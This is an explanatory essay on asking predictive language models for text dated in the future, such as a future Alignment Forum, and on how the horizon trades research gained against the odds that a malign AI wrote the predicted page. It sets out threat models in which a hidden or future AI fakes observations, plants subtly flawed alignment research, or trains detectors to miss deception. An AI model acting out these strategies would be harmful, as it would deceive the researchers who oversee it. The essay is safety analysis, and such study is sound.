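# How far ahead to condition a predictive model when future text may be written by AI

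## What does it mean to ask a predictor for text from the future?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Engineers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet, adjusting the program until it assigns high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next at each point. When someone gives the finished model the opening of a document, called the prompt, it returns a plausible continuation, such as the rest of a recipe or news story.

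In 2022 a small group of AI alignment researchers asked what would happen if the opening carried a future date. Alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that pursue what people want them to pursue, and the researchers worried that the field might not finish its work in time. Suppose you showed a very good model a page of the Alignment Forum, a website where many alignment researchers publish, dated five years ahead. The model would fill the page with its best prediction of the research posted by then, and people could start using that research now. But by then AI systems with bad intentions may have written some of the posts, so it matters how far ahead the date is.

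### Predicting what a camera will show

Nobody knows in detail what goes on inside a language model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), the longest treatment of language models as predictors, lists several possibilities, including a loose bundle of rules of thumb and a deceptive agent trying to gain power. It then adopts the working assumption that the model is a predictor, which has some picture of how the world works and outputs the text that someone would most likely observe, given the text so far.

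Their way of thinking about predictors comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system uses a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible course of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a fake. The model correctly predicts footage that appears to show the diamond on its pedestal, even though the owner has lost the real one.

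Hubinger and colleagues extend this to text by treating a language model's "camera" as the whole process that turns the world into training data. People write things, some of the writing reaches the internet, and software collects it, filters it and cuts it into tokens. To predict this data well, a model needs some representation of the world that produced it, since what people write depends on where they are and what has happened to them. They expect the model to represent a writer's immediate surroundings in the most detail and distant events only roughly.

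No prompt can condition a predictive model on something that could never have entered its training data. The documents in a training set also don't arrive in chronological order, as video frames do, so a document's date is another hidden fact that the model has to estimate from the text.

### Conditioning

Conditioning a predictor means giving it an observation to treat as true and reading what it predicts will follow. A prompt does this, and so can fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples.

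Conditioning on a future event changes what one should believe about the past as well as the future. In the 2023 paper's example, if someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably in the ground yesterday. The find is evidence about the past even though it doesn't cause anything there. A good predictor treats a prompt as evidence in the same way. It infers which states of the world would most likely have produced the prompt, then predicts what follows from those states. Hubinger and colleagues call the first step back inference.

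The result of back inference depends on the information the model already has. Hubinger gives the example of conditioning a model on the observation that he has left the San Francisco Bay Area. If the model has little information about him, the most likely explanation may be that he went home to his family. But he grew up in the Bay Area, so a model with that information would need another explanation and might infer an earthquake. The prompt's writer never mentioned an earthquake and may not notice that the predicted world now contains one.

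### Why one can condition on a claim and never on a fact

A predictor can be asked to suppose that a vault's camera shows a diamond, but not that the diamond is safe. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of supposition an observation conditional. Likewise, a predictor can be asked to suppose that a document claiming to solve the alignment problem exists, but not that the document actually solves it.

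The researchers tried this with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. When they gave it only the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the continuation began with a denial that any single solution exists. That is a fair prediction of what an article with that heading would contain if somebody wrote it today. When they put "ARC Technical Report" (ARC is the Alignment Research Center) before the heading, the continuation was introduced as a full solution, with a promise of principles and strategies for designing AI systems. The new heading only secured the kind of document that claims to have a solution, even though the second continuation looks like a better answer. The researchers say they could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt at a solution.

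Conditioning on more observations narrows the gap between what is observed and what is true. Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, imagined a researcher named Alice who claims to have solved 47 open problems in mathematics and alignment, with proofs confirmed by three proof-checking programs and seven well-regarded people. A predictor that takes this as true should predict a very capable Alice. But each confirmation is also only an observation, and Jermyn notes that in the predicted world Alice might have seized power and rigged the checks. He proposes having the model write out some of the proofs and then checking them in the real world. This helps with proofs, but much alignment research consists of experiments and informal arguments, which can't be checked as mechanically.

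### Who proposed it, and why

More than one person contributed to the idea. Jermyn's post answered a question from Evan Hubinger, who began this line of work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and later joined the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger had asked whether well-chosen conditions could expose a simulated assistant that only pretended to be helpful. Jermyn also proposed a second use for conditioning, which was to predict the work of human researchers who have had plenty of time. In his scenario, humanity bans research on machine-learning capabilities in 2000, keeps the ban for two thousand years, and then publishes a textbook on alignment, which the model is asked to write out.

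Two posts followed on 18 July 2022, both by researchers whom Hubinger was mentoring. Jose (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, credits the strategy to a writer known as Janus. Treutlein (2022), in *Training goals for large language models*, credits his main idea to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. Three days later, Jermyn proposed the plainest version in *Conditioning generative models with restrictions* (2022), which was to ask for a copy of the Alignment Forum from five years in the future, with no other condition. This would advance the field by five years.

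In September 2022, Lucassen and Hubinger's *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* described a more elaborate prompt. The user writes the press statements, news articles and research papers they would expect to see if, say, the whole world had agreed to cooperate on alignment, then ends with a title such as "Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030" for the model to continue. The 2023 paper by Hubinger, Jermyn, Treutlein, Rubi Hudson and Kate Woolverton combined these ideas into one long argument. Its example request is "what will be on the Alignment Forum in 2050".

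Jose argues for using a predictor, rather than building an AI system that tries to do good alignment research, because a predictor ranks outcomes by how likely they are, while an optimiser ranks them by how well they score. If asked for a lot of paperclips, a predictor describes somebody going to a shop to buy them, whereas an optimiser might do something far stranger to get more. Treutlein adds that it should be easier to teach a model what text looks like than to teach it human values. Hubinger and colleagues call careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of predictive models.

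### What the proposal takes for granted

All of these authors assume an idealised model, and they mostly say so. They assume that it predicts accurately and that it stays accurate under any condition one imposes. Jermyn admitted that much depends on the second assumption, because if accuracy fails under unusual conditions, most of the exciting uses fail too. In his follow-up he therefore assumed a weaker model, which can handle futures consistent with its training data but not altered pasts. This rules out conditioning on the ban in the year 2000.

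The idealised model also has no goals of its own. Hubinger and colleagues mean by this that each output is the best prediction available, and that the model never makes a worse prediction now to make later ones easier. *Simulators* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, puts a similar idea in terms of simulation. It says that GPT models do not seem to be agents overall, but that a prompt can make them behave in goal-directed ways. A predictor without goals will still reproduce the behaviour of someone who has them if it is predicting that person's text.

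Last, the model generalises to later dates. But Treutlein observed that if "2030" merely appears in the prompt, the prompt could belong to either a real text from 2030 or one written today by somebody pretending to live in 2030. A commenter on his post searched the forum LessWrong for such pretence and soon found a writing game called Wikipedia Articles from the Future. Hubinger and colleagues suggest two remedies. Developers could train the model on documents in date order, so that every training step is a prediction forwards in time. Or they could attach the true date and web address to each training document, so that a user can later specify a future date. Hubinger and colleagues doubted that the models of their day made real predictions about the future.

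One commenter on Jermyn's first post thought the proposal was closer to science fiction than to engineering. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds, so the commenter saw no reason to expect a language model to simulate a world internally. This seems right as an objection to the idea of a model simulating two thousand years. It is a weaker objection to the modest version of the proposal, because Hubinger and colleagues need only some model of the world, however coarse, that observations can update. The choice of date matters if changing it changes the predicted author.

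### Weighing explanations with odds

Back inference compares explanations, and odds are the easiest way to do the comparison by hand. Odds of 1 to 99 for a hypothesis mean one chance that it is true against ninety-nine that it is false, or a probability of 1%. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, is a single multiplication when one writes it in odds:

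odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Hubinger and colleagues remark that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would work equally well as the title of a serious prompt or an April Fools' post. To use invented numbers, if one post in a hundred is a joke, the odds of a joke are 1 to 99 before we see the title. If a title this grand is 20 times as likely on a joke as on a serious post, seeing it changes the odds to 20 to 99. The title alone has then raised the probability of a joke from 1% to 20 ÷ (20 + 99), or about 17%, though a serious post is still more likely.

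The answer depends only on the ratio between how often the title appears on jokes and how often it appears on serious posts. It is the same whether the title appears on one joke in a thousand and one serious post in twenty thousand, or on one in ten and one in two hundred. Further evidence multiplies the odds in the same way if it is independent of the earlier evidence under each hypothesis. The 2023 paper suggests adding the observation that the post was up on several different days. If that is ten times likelier for a serious post, the odds of a joke drop from 20 to 99 to 2 to 99, a probability of about 2%.

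Lucassen and Hubinger apply the same rule to a worse hypothesis than a joke, that a malign AI is responsible for the text. A malign AI is a powerful AI with aims contrary to ours that controls or manipulates what appears in the predicted world.

### Which date?

The horizon, T, is the number of years between the present and the requested date. Proposed horizons vary widely. Jermyn suggested five years, without a calculation to support it, and told readers who thought that too risky to pick a shorter time. The example in the 2023 paper is set 27 years after its publication, and the textbook from the year 4000 is nearly two thousand years away.

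T can also be zero. A predictor might treat a remarkable piece of alignment research as something that has appeared today, in a present that differs from the real one in whatever way best explains the research. Hubinger and colleagues call this predicting a counterfactual present. They find difficulties both with this and with predicting the future, and are "generally agnostic" about which is better for usefulness or for safety.

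## What does a later date add to the research?

A later date adds the work that people would do between now and then. The examples in Jermyn's posts range from a copy of the Alignment Forum five years ahead to a textbook from the year 4000. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, the world that writes the textbook maintains a ban on machine-learning research by treating any chip with more than 10,000 transistors as a controlled substance, and it spends 2% of its GDP on alignment. If GDP stayed constant, two thousand years of that spending would equal forty years of the world's total output. People then spend another century building proof checkers and reading the book independently.

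Jermyn worried that even this might be too little. If alignment needs more time or money than the prompt allows, the most likely world in which someone still announces a solution may be one where the researchers are confused, or where somebody built a powerful AI after all. He suggested asking for several textbooks, from worlds with different timelines, resources and restrictions, and comparing them. Nobody knows how many years alignment research needs, so it's hard to say how much each extra year adds, especially for distant dates. It's easier to say which kinds of research benefit from extra years and what stops the benefit.

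### Years and people

Research is serial when each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose a problem takes ten such steps of a year each. One researcher would need ten years to solve it, and so would a thousand. If a problem instead consists of a hundred separate experiments, each a year's work for one person, ten researchers would need ten years and a hundred would need one.

With N researchers and a horizon of T years, the two kinds of progress are:

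experiments finished = N × T

steps finished = T ÷ (length of a step)

N doesn't appear in the second line, so extra people raise only the first quantity, while a later date raises both. Extra runs of the predictor also raise only the first, so they can replace extra people but not extra years.

Most research combines steps that must be done in order with steps that can be done at the same time. Somebody has to think of a good test for deception before anyone can run it on fifty models, but then fifty teams can run it at once. If a project would take one person twenty years, and ten of those are spent on steps that each depend on the last, it would still take ten years with unlimited staff. A predicted copy of the forum from five years ahead therefore can't contain the result.

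Jermyn expected his five-year request to work well if alignment is a broad subject that splits into many subproblems. If it is a deep subject, where one insight depends on another, he thought the predictor would need to cover much more time. He didn't claim to know which it is. Hubinger and colleagues also say that short time spans limit how much serial research one can extract, and they think this makes the approach much less competitive, meaning less useful than other ways of using an equally strong model.

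### The work the model has to do itself

No training document contains research from 2031, so a model asked to predict it has to work out what researchers would find. If a finding takes hard thinking, the model has to do something equivalent to that thinking.

Jermyn told a commenter that simulating twice as much history should take at most twice as much computation, and less if the model has learnt to take shortcuts. Hubinger and colleagues add that a model can reason in writing before it answers, which gives it more computation and breaks one hard prediction into several easier ones. But more computation only helps a model that can take each step correctly. Dating the prompt 2050 won't help a model that can't tell a valid proof from an invalid one.

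The model's ability therefore limits what a later date can add. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "capability elicitation frontier" for the point at which a request calls for exactly as much ability as the model has. They admit that asking for more often still gets the model's best output. But a more impressive request makes an AI author more likely, so going past the frontier adds risk without improving quality.

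They propose finding the frontier by trial. One writes a list of conditions, each less likely than the last, measures how good the output is under each, and stops when the output no longer improves. For dates, this would mean asking for the forum three months ahead, then one, two and five years ahead, and grading the posts. If the two-year posts are better than the one-year posts and the five-year posts are no better than the two-year ones, one should use the two-year date.

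Grading the research is the hard part. Anyone can test code by running it, and a proof checker can test a formal proof, but an informal argument about why a training method is safe needs a reader who can judge it. A reader who can't tell a real advance from a fluent imitation may keep choosing later dates because the posts sound more advanced. The frontier also moves as models improve, so the right number of years for one model won't hold for its successor.

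### What people could do in five years

Even a stronger model has a limit, because Hubinger and colleagues want it to predict people, and the only plausible author of work that no group of people could do is an AI. They set the limit at what any group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions over a reasonable period, "say e.g. five years", and call it the "max human" level.

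The five years here measure how hard the task is, not a calendar date. People with limited budgets who disagree about what to work on will write the real Alignment Forum of five years ahead, so it should fall well short of max human. The textbook from the year 4000 would be far above that level. Elsewhere, though, the paper rules out only what lies beyond "any conceivable human society", a looser limit that would seem to allow the textbook. The five-year figure is a rough example, and the paper gives no calculation for it.

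They also have a reason for not wanting much more. They hope the first models able to transform the world will have abilities below the maximum human level, and that people can use those abilities to align the next, stronger models. The research then only has to be good enough to get people through one transition, so a complete theory of alignment would be welcome but isn't necessary.

### How far ahead a model can see

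A guess about 2031 will be worse than a guess about next week, but so far I have treated them as equally good.

Predicting 2031 is harder than predicting next week because what is already under way is less of a guide after five years of surprises. Training on documents in date order should help, but Hubinger and colleagues note that a steady stream of documents trains the model to predict only across tiny gaps. Developers could leave large gaps on purpose, but the model would have very few to learn from, since thirty years of web text hold only six separate five-year gaps.

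They think a model that reliably predicts a minute ahead could be run repeatedly to predict further, but they are less confident that it could predict far ahead in a single step. Errors also accumulate over repeated steps. If each month's prediction had, hypothetically, a 97% chance of staying close to what would really happen, twelve in a row would have a 69% chance and sixty in a row would have a 16% chance.

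Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured how quickly models go out of date. They trained small models (411 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network) from scratch, each on web text from a single year. They repeated this for three large collections that between them run from 2013 to 2025, and tested the models on text from other years. Some years are harder to predict than others, so they subtracted the loss, or prediction error, of a model trained on the test year itself:

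excess loss = loss of the model trained on year s, tested on year t − loss of the model trained on year t, tested on year t

The excess grew smoothly with the distance between the two years, and it grew faster when a model trained on the past had to predict the future than the other way round. Some of the drift comes from how the text was collected. In 2017 Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage, and the number of distinct websites in them doubled or tripled. A model that predicts future text has to anticipate such changes too. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models trained on old Polish texts, reviews earlier work and reports that making the model bigger doesn't fix the problem by itself. Further training on newer text recovers only part of the loss.

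*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) tests prediction over decades, using a 13-billion-parameter model, talkie, trained on English text from before 1931. The researchers gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how unlikely each one was under the model. This surprisal rose after 1930, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The model seems to have predicted events of 2000 about as poorly as those of 1970. However, some later text had slipped into its training data, and it had learned a few facts about the Second World War and the United Nations, so the surprisal measured for the early decades is probably too low.

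### Forecasting research

Surprise at web pages or news events only indirectly measures what a predictor needs here. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of research directly in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They turned 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026 into 17,429 questions and put these to six models. On results from after its training cutoff (the date at which its training data ends), GPT-5.4 picked the approach that worked from four candidates 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But it was right only 49.1% of the time about whether a given result would appear by a given date. None of the six models scored above 52.6% on those questions, and answering "no" every time would have scored 57%.

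All six models also expected results later than they actually came, GPT-5.4 by nine and a half months on average. If that pattern holds over longer periods, a page dated 2031 might describe only the progress the real field will have made by 2030, so the later date would add less to the research than expected.

GPT-5.4's accuracy on the four-way questions was only 3.8 percentage points lower for results published after its training cutoff. This is mild support for looking ahead, but the cutoff is August 2025 and the last result is from March 2026, so the test covers at most seven months of future. When people and an older model, GPT-4o, had the same evidence about 100 AI results, people correctly judged whether a result would appear 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the model. The researchers had told people to skip anything they recognised, but some may still have relied on memory.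 Still, the gap suggests that some of the models' errors come from their own limitations rather than from the difficulty of predicting the future.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, asked for something closer to a forum page. They gave models the machine-learning papers on a topic up to a certain month and asked for five ideas that researchers would pursue next. A second model then checked the ideas against papers from roughly the following three months. Across 624 such tests, GPT-4.1 had at least one idea matched 48.7% of the time when it worked from recent abstracts, and 75.6% when it first condensed the literature into a paragraph. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 94.9% with the same method. But the Qwen2.5 models' ideas were broader, and a broad idea matches more papers. The models may also have seen some of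 the later papers in training.

This kind of memory affects most tests of foresight. Developers' stated cutoffs are unreliable, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), partly because later rounds of training can introduce newer information. In *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), the larger modern open models had memorized economic outcomes, which a date in the prompt could lead them to recall. A model that has memorized the outcomes it is meant to predict seems more accurate at short range than it is, so accuracy may fall more steeply just after the cutoff than these tests show.

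Tests on news have the same weakness but cover a longer period. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, generated 31,510 questions from news articles dated January 2020 to December 2024. The models' accuracy fell over that period by an average of 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice ones. It kept falling even when the models could look up news articles. The models had probably been trained on much of the earlier news, so part of the fall comes from having less to recall and part from weak forecasting, and the averages don't separate the two.

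Forecasts of real events that were still open when the models answered give cleaner evidence, but over much shorter periods. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), both the models and the prediction markets they competed with generally forecast better as the event came closer, though some models beat the markets when the event was further away. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the benchmark questions drawn from regularly updated datasets had answers at only 7, 30 and 90 days. No current model is old enough for anyone to have scored its five-year forecasts.

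### How much accuracy the research needs

A predictor can be wrong about 2031 and still write something useful. A valid proof is valid even if nobody would have found it by then, and the same is true of a good argument or a clever experimental design. In tests by Wu and colleagues, an automated grader scored approaches that the models proposed themselves. Feasibility averaged between 4.8 and 6.0 out of 10, depending on the model, while even GPT-5.4 scored only 3.3 for resemblance to what scientists actually did. Feasibility should matter more to someone who wants ideas.

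Experimental results, however, have to be checked by running the experiment. Suppose a predicted post from 2031 reports that a certain training method removed deceptive behaviour from forty models. Readers can rely on this only if the experiment would really have come out that way, and they can't tell that from the post, because a false result can be just as plausible as a true one. They can treat it as a suggestion and run the experiment themselves, but that saves only the time needed to think of it. So even a very good five-year forum copy would probably be worth less than five years of research, especially in the most experimental parts of the field.

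### The shape of the curve

These limits suggest a benefit that rises with the horizon and then flattens. A simple way to draw it is to say that the first year ahead is worth one year of real research, and that each further year is worth a fixed fraction r of the year before, because the model follows events less and less well. The total at horizon T is then:

benefit = (1 − r^T) ÷ (1 − r)

The table gives the result, in years of real research, for two invented values of r.

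| Horizon | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 years | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 5 years | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 10 years | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| 20 years | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| 2,000 years | 3.3 | 10.0 |

With r at 0.7, the five-year request yields most of the available research, and the textbook from the year 4000 adds about half a year more. With r at 0.9, going from five years to ten adds another 2.4 years of research, which is a lot to give up. A better model has a higher r, so its curve flattens at a later date.

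Nobody has measured r for research. Thomas and colleagues found a smooth decay in web text, which makes a steady loss a reasonable guess over a few years, and talkie's levelling off fits a curve that has gone flat after some decades. The early part of the curve would have a different shape for serial research. If the result one needs is the eighth in a chain of year-long steps, the first seven years bring only partial results, and the eighth is worth more than all of them together, provided the model can still follow the chain that far. At later dates the curve could turn down, because a model that can no longer follow the research will still produce confident posts, and somebody has to read them to find out which are good.

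## Why does a later date make an AI author more likely?

A predictor has to guess who will be writing on the date in the prompt. This is easy for next month, when the same people will probably be posting about much the same things, but much harder for 2046, because somebody may have built a malign AI by then. The predictor has to give some weight to worlds where this has happened, and when it draws its text from one of them, the reader gets what the AI would have written.

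### An AI that arrives later and an AI already in place

Lucassen and Hubinger's *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* separates two ways a malign AI can come to shape a predicted page. Someone in the predicted world may build the AI after today but before the date asked for. Or the AI may already exist without the public knowing, and may stage events to control what people see.

Only the chance that a misaligned AI arrives later grows with the horizon, because each extra year gives people in the predicted world more time to build one. Lucassen and Hubinger expect that a predictor asked for a thousand years of history, under weak conditions, would probably predict a world that at some point fails to solve alignment and builds a misaligned AI. With ten years, they write, "maybe we'd be fine".

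Changing the date in the prompt doesn't affect whether a malign AI already exists. Hubinger and colleagues treat the predictor's probability that one exists now as a floor, because if such an AI can fake any observation, no condition on the future can make a malign author less likely than that. They warn that the floor could be quite high by the time anyone has a predictor this good, if only because of uncertainty about what other AI companies have built.

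The predictor's text reflects the probabilities it assigns, whatever the user believes about hidden AIs. If it assigns a 1% probability to a hidden AI existing, about one page in a hundred will come from a world that has one, even if the real world has none. The user may well be right that no such AI exists. Lucassen and Hubinger assume this, because if a malign AI already controls the real world, the choice of prompt no longer matters.

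### Adding up the years

The baseline, q0, is the predictor's probability that a malign AI already exists today. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that one arises, given that none has arisen yet. The term comes from statistics, where it might describe the chance that a machine breaks down this year, given that it has worked until now. At horizon T the predicted world is natural only if there is no malign AI today and each of the T years passes without one:

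natural share n = (1 − q0) × (1 − h)^T

chance of a malign AI = 1 − n

The table gives this chance for two invented inputs, q0 = 1% and h = 2% a year, when the prompt's only condition is a date.

| Horizon | Already in place today | Arrived since | Chance of a malign AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 1 year | 1% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 5 years | 1% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| 10 years | 1% | 18.1% | 19.1% |
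| 20 years | 1% | 32.9% | 33.9% |

AI already in place accounts for a third of the risk at one year and about 3% at twenty years, so h matters much more than q0 except at near dates. Lowering h to 1% would reduce the five-year risk from 10.5% to 5.9%, and raising h to 4% would increase it to 19.3%. Doubling q0 would only increase it to 11.4%.

With these inputs, the example request, made in 2023 for the Alignment Forum in 2050, would have had a 43% chance of a malign AI. The chance passes one half after 34 years. A textbook from the year 4000 would almost certainly come from a world with a malign AI. The annual chance h would have to be about one in 21,000 for a request two thousand years ahead to have a 90% chance of being natural. The proposal to request that textbook therefore included a ban on machine-learning research, meant to push h down that far.

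A constant h keeps the arithmetic simple, but the real rate surely changes. It would rise as companies get closer to building powerful systems and fall if people solved alignment or agreed to stop. The formula also assumes that a malign AI, once it has control, keeps it.

Both numbers are the predictor's estimates, so a user can't replace them with more hopeful ones. Hubinger and colleagues suggest querying the model for the probabilities of various future events before conditioning on them. This should work for a war or a ban, which would be in the news, but less well for a hidden takeover, because the model can only be queried about things someone would observe.

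The 10.5% is the chance that a whole page comes from a world where a malign AI can decide every line. Otherwise the page comes from a natural world. A few bad sentences on every page would be easier to deal with, because a reader could throw them out and keep the rest.

### A superb chess game in 1990 and in 2022

The calculation so far leaves out the page's content. Hubinger and colleagues use chess to show why content matters. The best guess about who played an exceptionally strong game would have been exceptional humans in 1990 but, if the game was strong enough, a computer in 2022.

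A superb game can be strong evidence that a computer played it, even if computers play few games. Suppose that computers play one game in a thousand, that all their games are superb, and that only one in 100,000 games played by people is superb. Before seeing the game, the odds that a computer played it are 1 to 999. A superb game is 100,000 times as likely from a computer, so seeing one changes the odds to 100,000 to 999, a probability of about 99%. If computers played badly, the same game would instead be evidence that a grandmaster played it.

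Research would work the same way once AI systems are better at it than people are. The predictor would learn little about the author from an ordinary post, but would treat a brilliant one as evidence of an AI. The later the date, the less brilliant a post has to be to suggest an AI author. With the inputs above, the odds of a malign AI are about 1 to 33 at a horizon of one year, so a post has to be 33 times as likely from a malign AI as from a natural world for the two explanations to be equally probable. The factor is 8.5 at five years, 4.2 at ten and 1.9 at twenty.

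If a malign AI is five times as likely as a human to write a particular post, then at one year the post raises the chance of a malign AI author from 3% to 13%, and the predictor still expects a human. At ten years, it raises the chance from 19% to 54%. Hubinger and colleagues argue, without numbers, that the further ahead one predicts, the less improbable a condition has to be before the model predicts a deceptive AI. But people also get more done in ten years than in one, so a given result is less surprising from them, which matters a good deal when the prompt demands a particular result.

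### Which authors are dangerous

Most text that AI systems write today is harmless. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading "The future of AI", and it produced a bland article about automation and jobs that ended by saying an AI writer had written it. They think the training data contained enough articles by AI systems for the model to predict that this was another one, though they concede that fine-tuning may have biased it towards calling itself an AI. Even if they are right, the model was imitating a harmless AI system that mass-produces articles.

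They still found the example very concerning. They think it is fairly safe to predict text by humans, even unusual ones, but not text by AI systems in general, because that includes the writing of systems nobody has built yet. As AI text takes up more of the internet, a predictor will also start from a higher probability that any given page has an AI author.

A benign AI author would not be a problem, and might be the best outcome. If people in the predicted world learn how to build a powerful AI that shares their goals, its posts should be better than theirs and just as honest. So h in the table covers only malign AIs.

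A human byline doesn't show that a text is safe, because a powerful AI could persuade, pay or deceive a person into writing what it wants. Hubinger and colleagues raise this problem with a plan to remove all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model would learn never to predict an AI's output. The plan might keep out text that an AI wrote itself, but not text that a person wrote on its behalf.

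Some cases fall between natural and malign worlds. A researcher in 2035 might have spent years discussing safety problems with an AI assistant whose ideas about them are slightly wrong. The researcher's post would contain those mistakes even though nobody was bribed and the assistant may have had no plan. The two categories don't cover this case, so the natural share probably includes some pages that a reader shouldn't trust either.

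### A modest predictor imitating a powerful AI

Any of this could cause harm even if the predictor isn't superintelligent and its training data contains no examples of a malign superintelligence. Hubinger and colleagues think it only has to understand that such an AI could exist and what it might try to do, which people already understand. They compare the predictor to a human alignment researcher who does his best to behave exactly as a malign superintelligence would. He is only as clever as other people, but taking his advice would be very unwise, and they think several hundred of him could threaten humanity's survival.

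A model that can't invent a new way to manipulate people can't put one into its prediction, however clever the AI it is predicting. This limits the harm and is a good reason to worry less about weak models. But anybody who asks for research wants a model that can write research, and a model that can write a sound argument can usually write one with a hidden mistake. For example, the predicted post might recommend a training method that appears to remove deception but only teaches the model to hide it. A model doesn't need superhuman skill to write such a post, which could mislead readers who want the method to work and don't check it closely enough.

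### The same worry in 2019

People were discussing this before large language models were any good. Armstrong and O'Rourke warned in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) that most oracles, which are AIs that can only answer questions, would still have a motive to manipulate their users through the content of their answers. One proposed remedy was the counterfactual oracle, whose answers a machine occasionally erases, at random, before anyone reads them. Only the erased answers are scored, by comparing them with what then happened, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing a reader.

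In *Contest*, Armstrong (2019) offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to put to such oracles. Wei Dai suggested asking for the best Alignment Forum posts of some future period, as they would be if nobody had seen the oracle's answer. He thought this could greatly speed up safety research and would be safe, because the oracle would only show people posts like those they would have written themselves. He also proposed a general version for newspapers and journals, "Plagiarize the future". *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) gave him the $350 prize for the best question to a counterfactual oracle.

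Another commenter, Chris Leong, asked what would happen if a different AI had written some of those posts to manipulate readers. The contest rules had not covered this. Armstrong's designs remove the oracle's own motive to deceive, but even an honest oracle will reproduce a dishonest post if it expects that post to appear on the forum. Wei Dai replied that one could ask for posts from a private forum within a safety research team. That would keep out an AI posting under a false name, but it wouldn't stop an AI that had already won over members of the team.

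### Would an AI bother to write for readers in its past?

This may seem far-fetched. If a malign AI had taken over the world by 2036, it would have no obvious reason to write fake alignment research for people in 2026, since nothing it published could change what had already happened. It would presumably be pursuing the goals it took over the world to achieve.

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* lists three possible reasons for a future AI to write with a predictor's users in mind. The AI may suspect that it is in a simulation, even if its world looks realistic. It knows that people once planned to ask predictors for text from its time, so it can't rule out that it exists only as part of such a prediction. If it does, real people will soon read what it writes.

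An AI may also want influence in worlds where it doesn't exist. Philosophers discuss this kind of choice using a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A stranger who can reliably predict your choices tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying gets you nothing, but people who are disposed to pay do better on average. In the same way, an AI that has gained control of its own world might spend a small share of its resources writing fake research there. A predictor in another world, where nobody has built this AI yet, would then predict the fake research and show it to its users.

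The last reason is evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe contains many AIs that reason in similar ways, one AI's decision to help the others is evidence that they will decide to help it too. So each AI might help others it will never meet.

Wei Dai pointed out in 2019 that the plan depends on the AI making a real sacrifice in its own world for the sake of a world that never came about. Many AIs might refuse, and nobody knows how a powerful AI would reason about such cases. But the sacrifice could be tiny. Lucassen and Hubinger imagine an AI that owns whole galaxies, for which a thousand years of fake research is a minor task. Hubinger and colleagues add that most malign AIs needn't care about fooling us, as long as some do and the predictor accounts for this.

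The main reply to the objection that a scheming AI author is far-fetched is that the alternative is far-fetched too. Humans are very unlikely to fully solve alignment within a year. If the prompt says that a full solution appears a year from now, a scheming AI only has to be a less unlikely author than humans to be the more probable explanation.

This reply is good when the prompt asks for a miracle. It is much weaker when the prompt asks only for the forum as it will be in five years, because people will quite likely be posting there anyway. But in that case the AI also has a more ordinary reason to write misleading posts, which is to fool the people of its own time. An AI trying to avoid detection in 2031 would like researchers in 2031 to use bad tests for deception. If the predictor reproduces the AI's posts, researchers in 2026 get the same bad tests, even if the AI never thought about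 2026.

The objection does lower the estimates. A malign AI that had wiped out the readers, or had no further use for them, might leave no forum behind, and a predictor asked for a forum page will exclude worlds without one. If three out of four malign AIs leave no forum, the chance of a malign AI in the illustration drops from 19% to 5.6% at ten years and from 34% to 11% at twenty years. The chance still about doubles over the second decade.

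The predictor could also suspect that it is in a simulation, which Hubinger and colleagues call anthropic capture. They imagine a future malign AI running many simulations of the predictor to influence its predictions. A predictor that took this seriously might expect the AI, or the people running the simulation, to alter the world at any moment. Conditioning can't rule this out, because anything we condition on could also happen in the simulation. A later date doesn't obviously increase this risk, though, so it is part of the minimum risk at any date, as is the risk from AI already in place.

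### Predictors that predict other predictors

Predictors will probably become better and more common over time. If researchers in 2031 use a predictor in their work, a model asked to predict their posts also has to predict that predictor's output. That predictor may have been predicting people who used a third one, and so on.

The horizon can be longer than the date in the prompt suggests if people writing at that date have read predictions of a later one. Suppose you ask for the forum five years ahead, and its writers have been reading their own predictions of the forum five years after that. Their posts will then contain ideas from ten years ahead, and a malign AI that arrives in year eight can influence them. In the illustration, the relevant chance rises from 10.5% towards 19%, and it goes higher if people in year ten are also reading predictions of a later forum.

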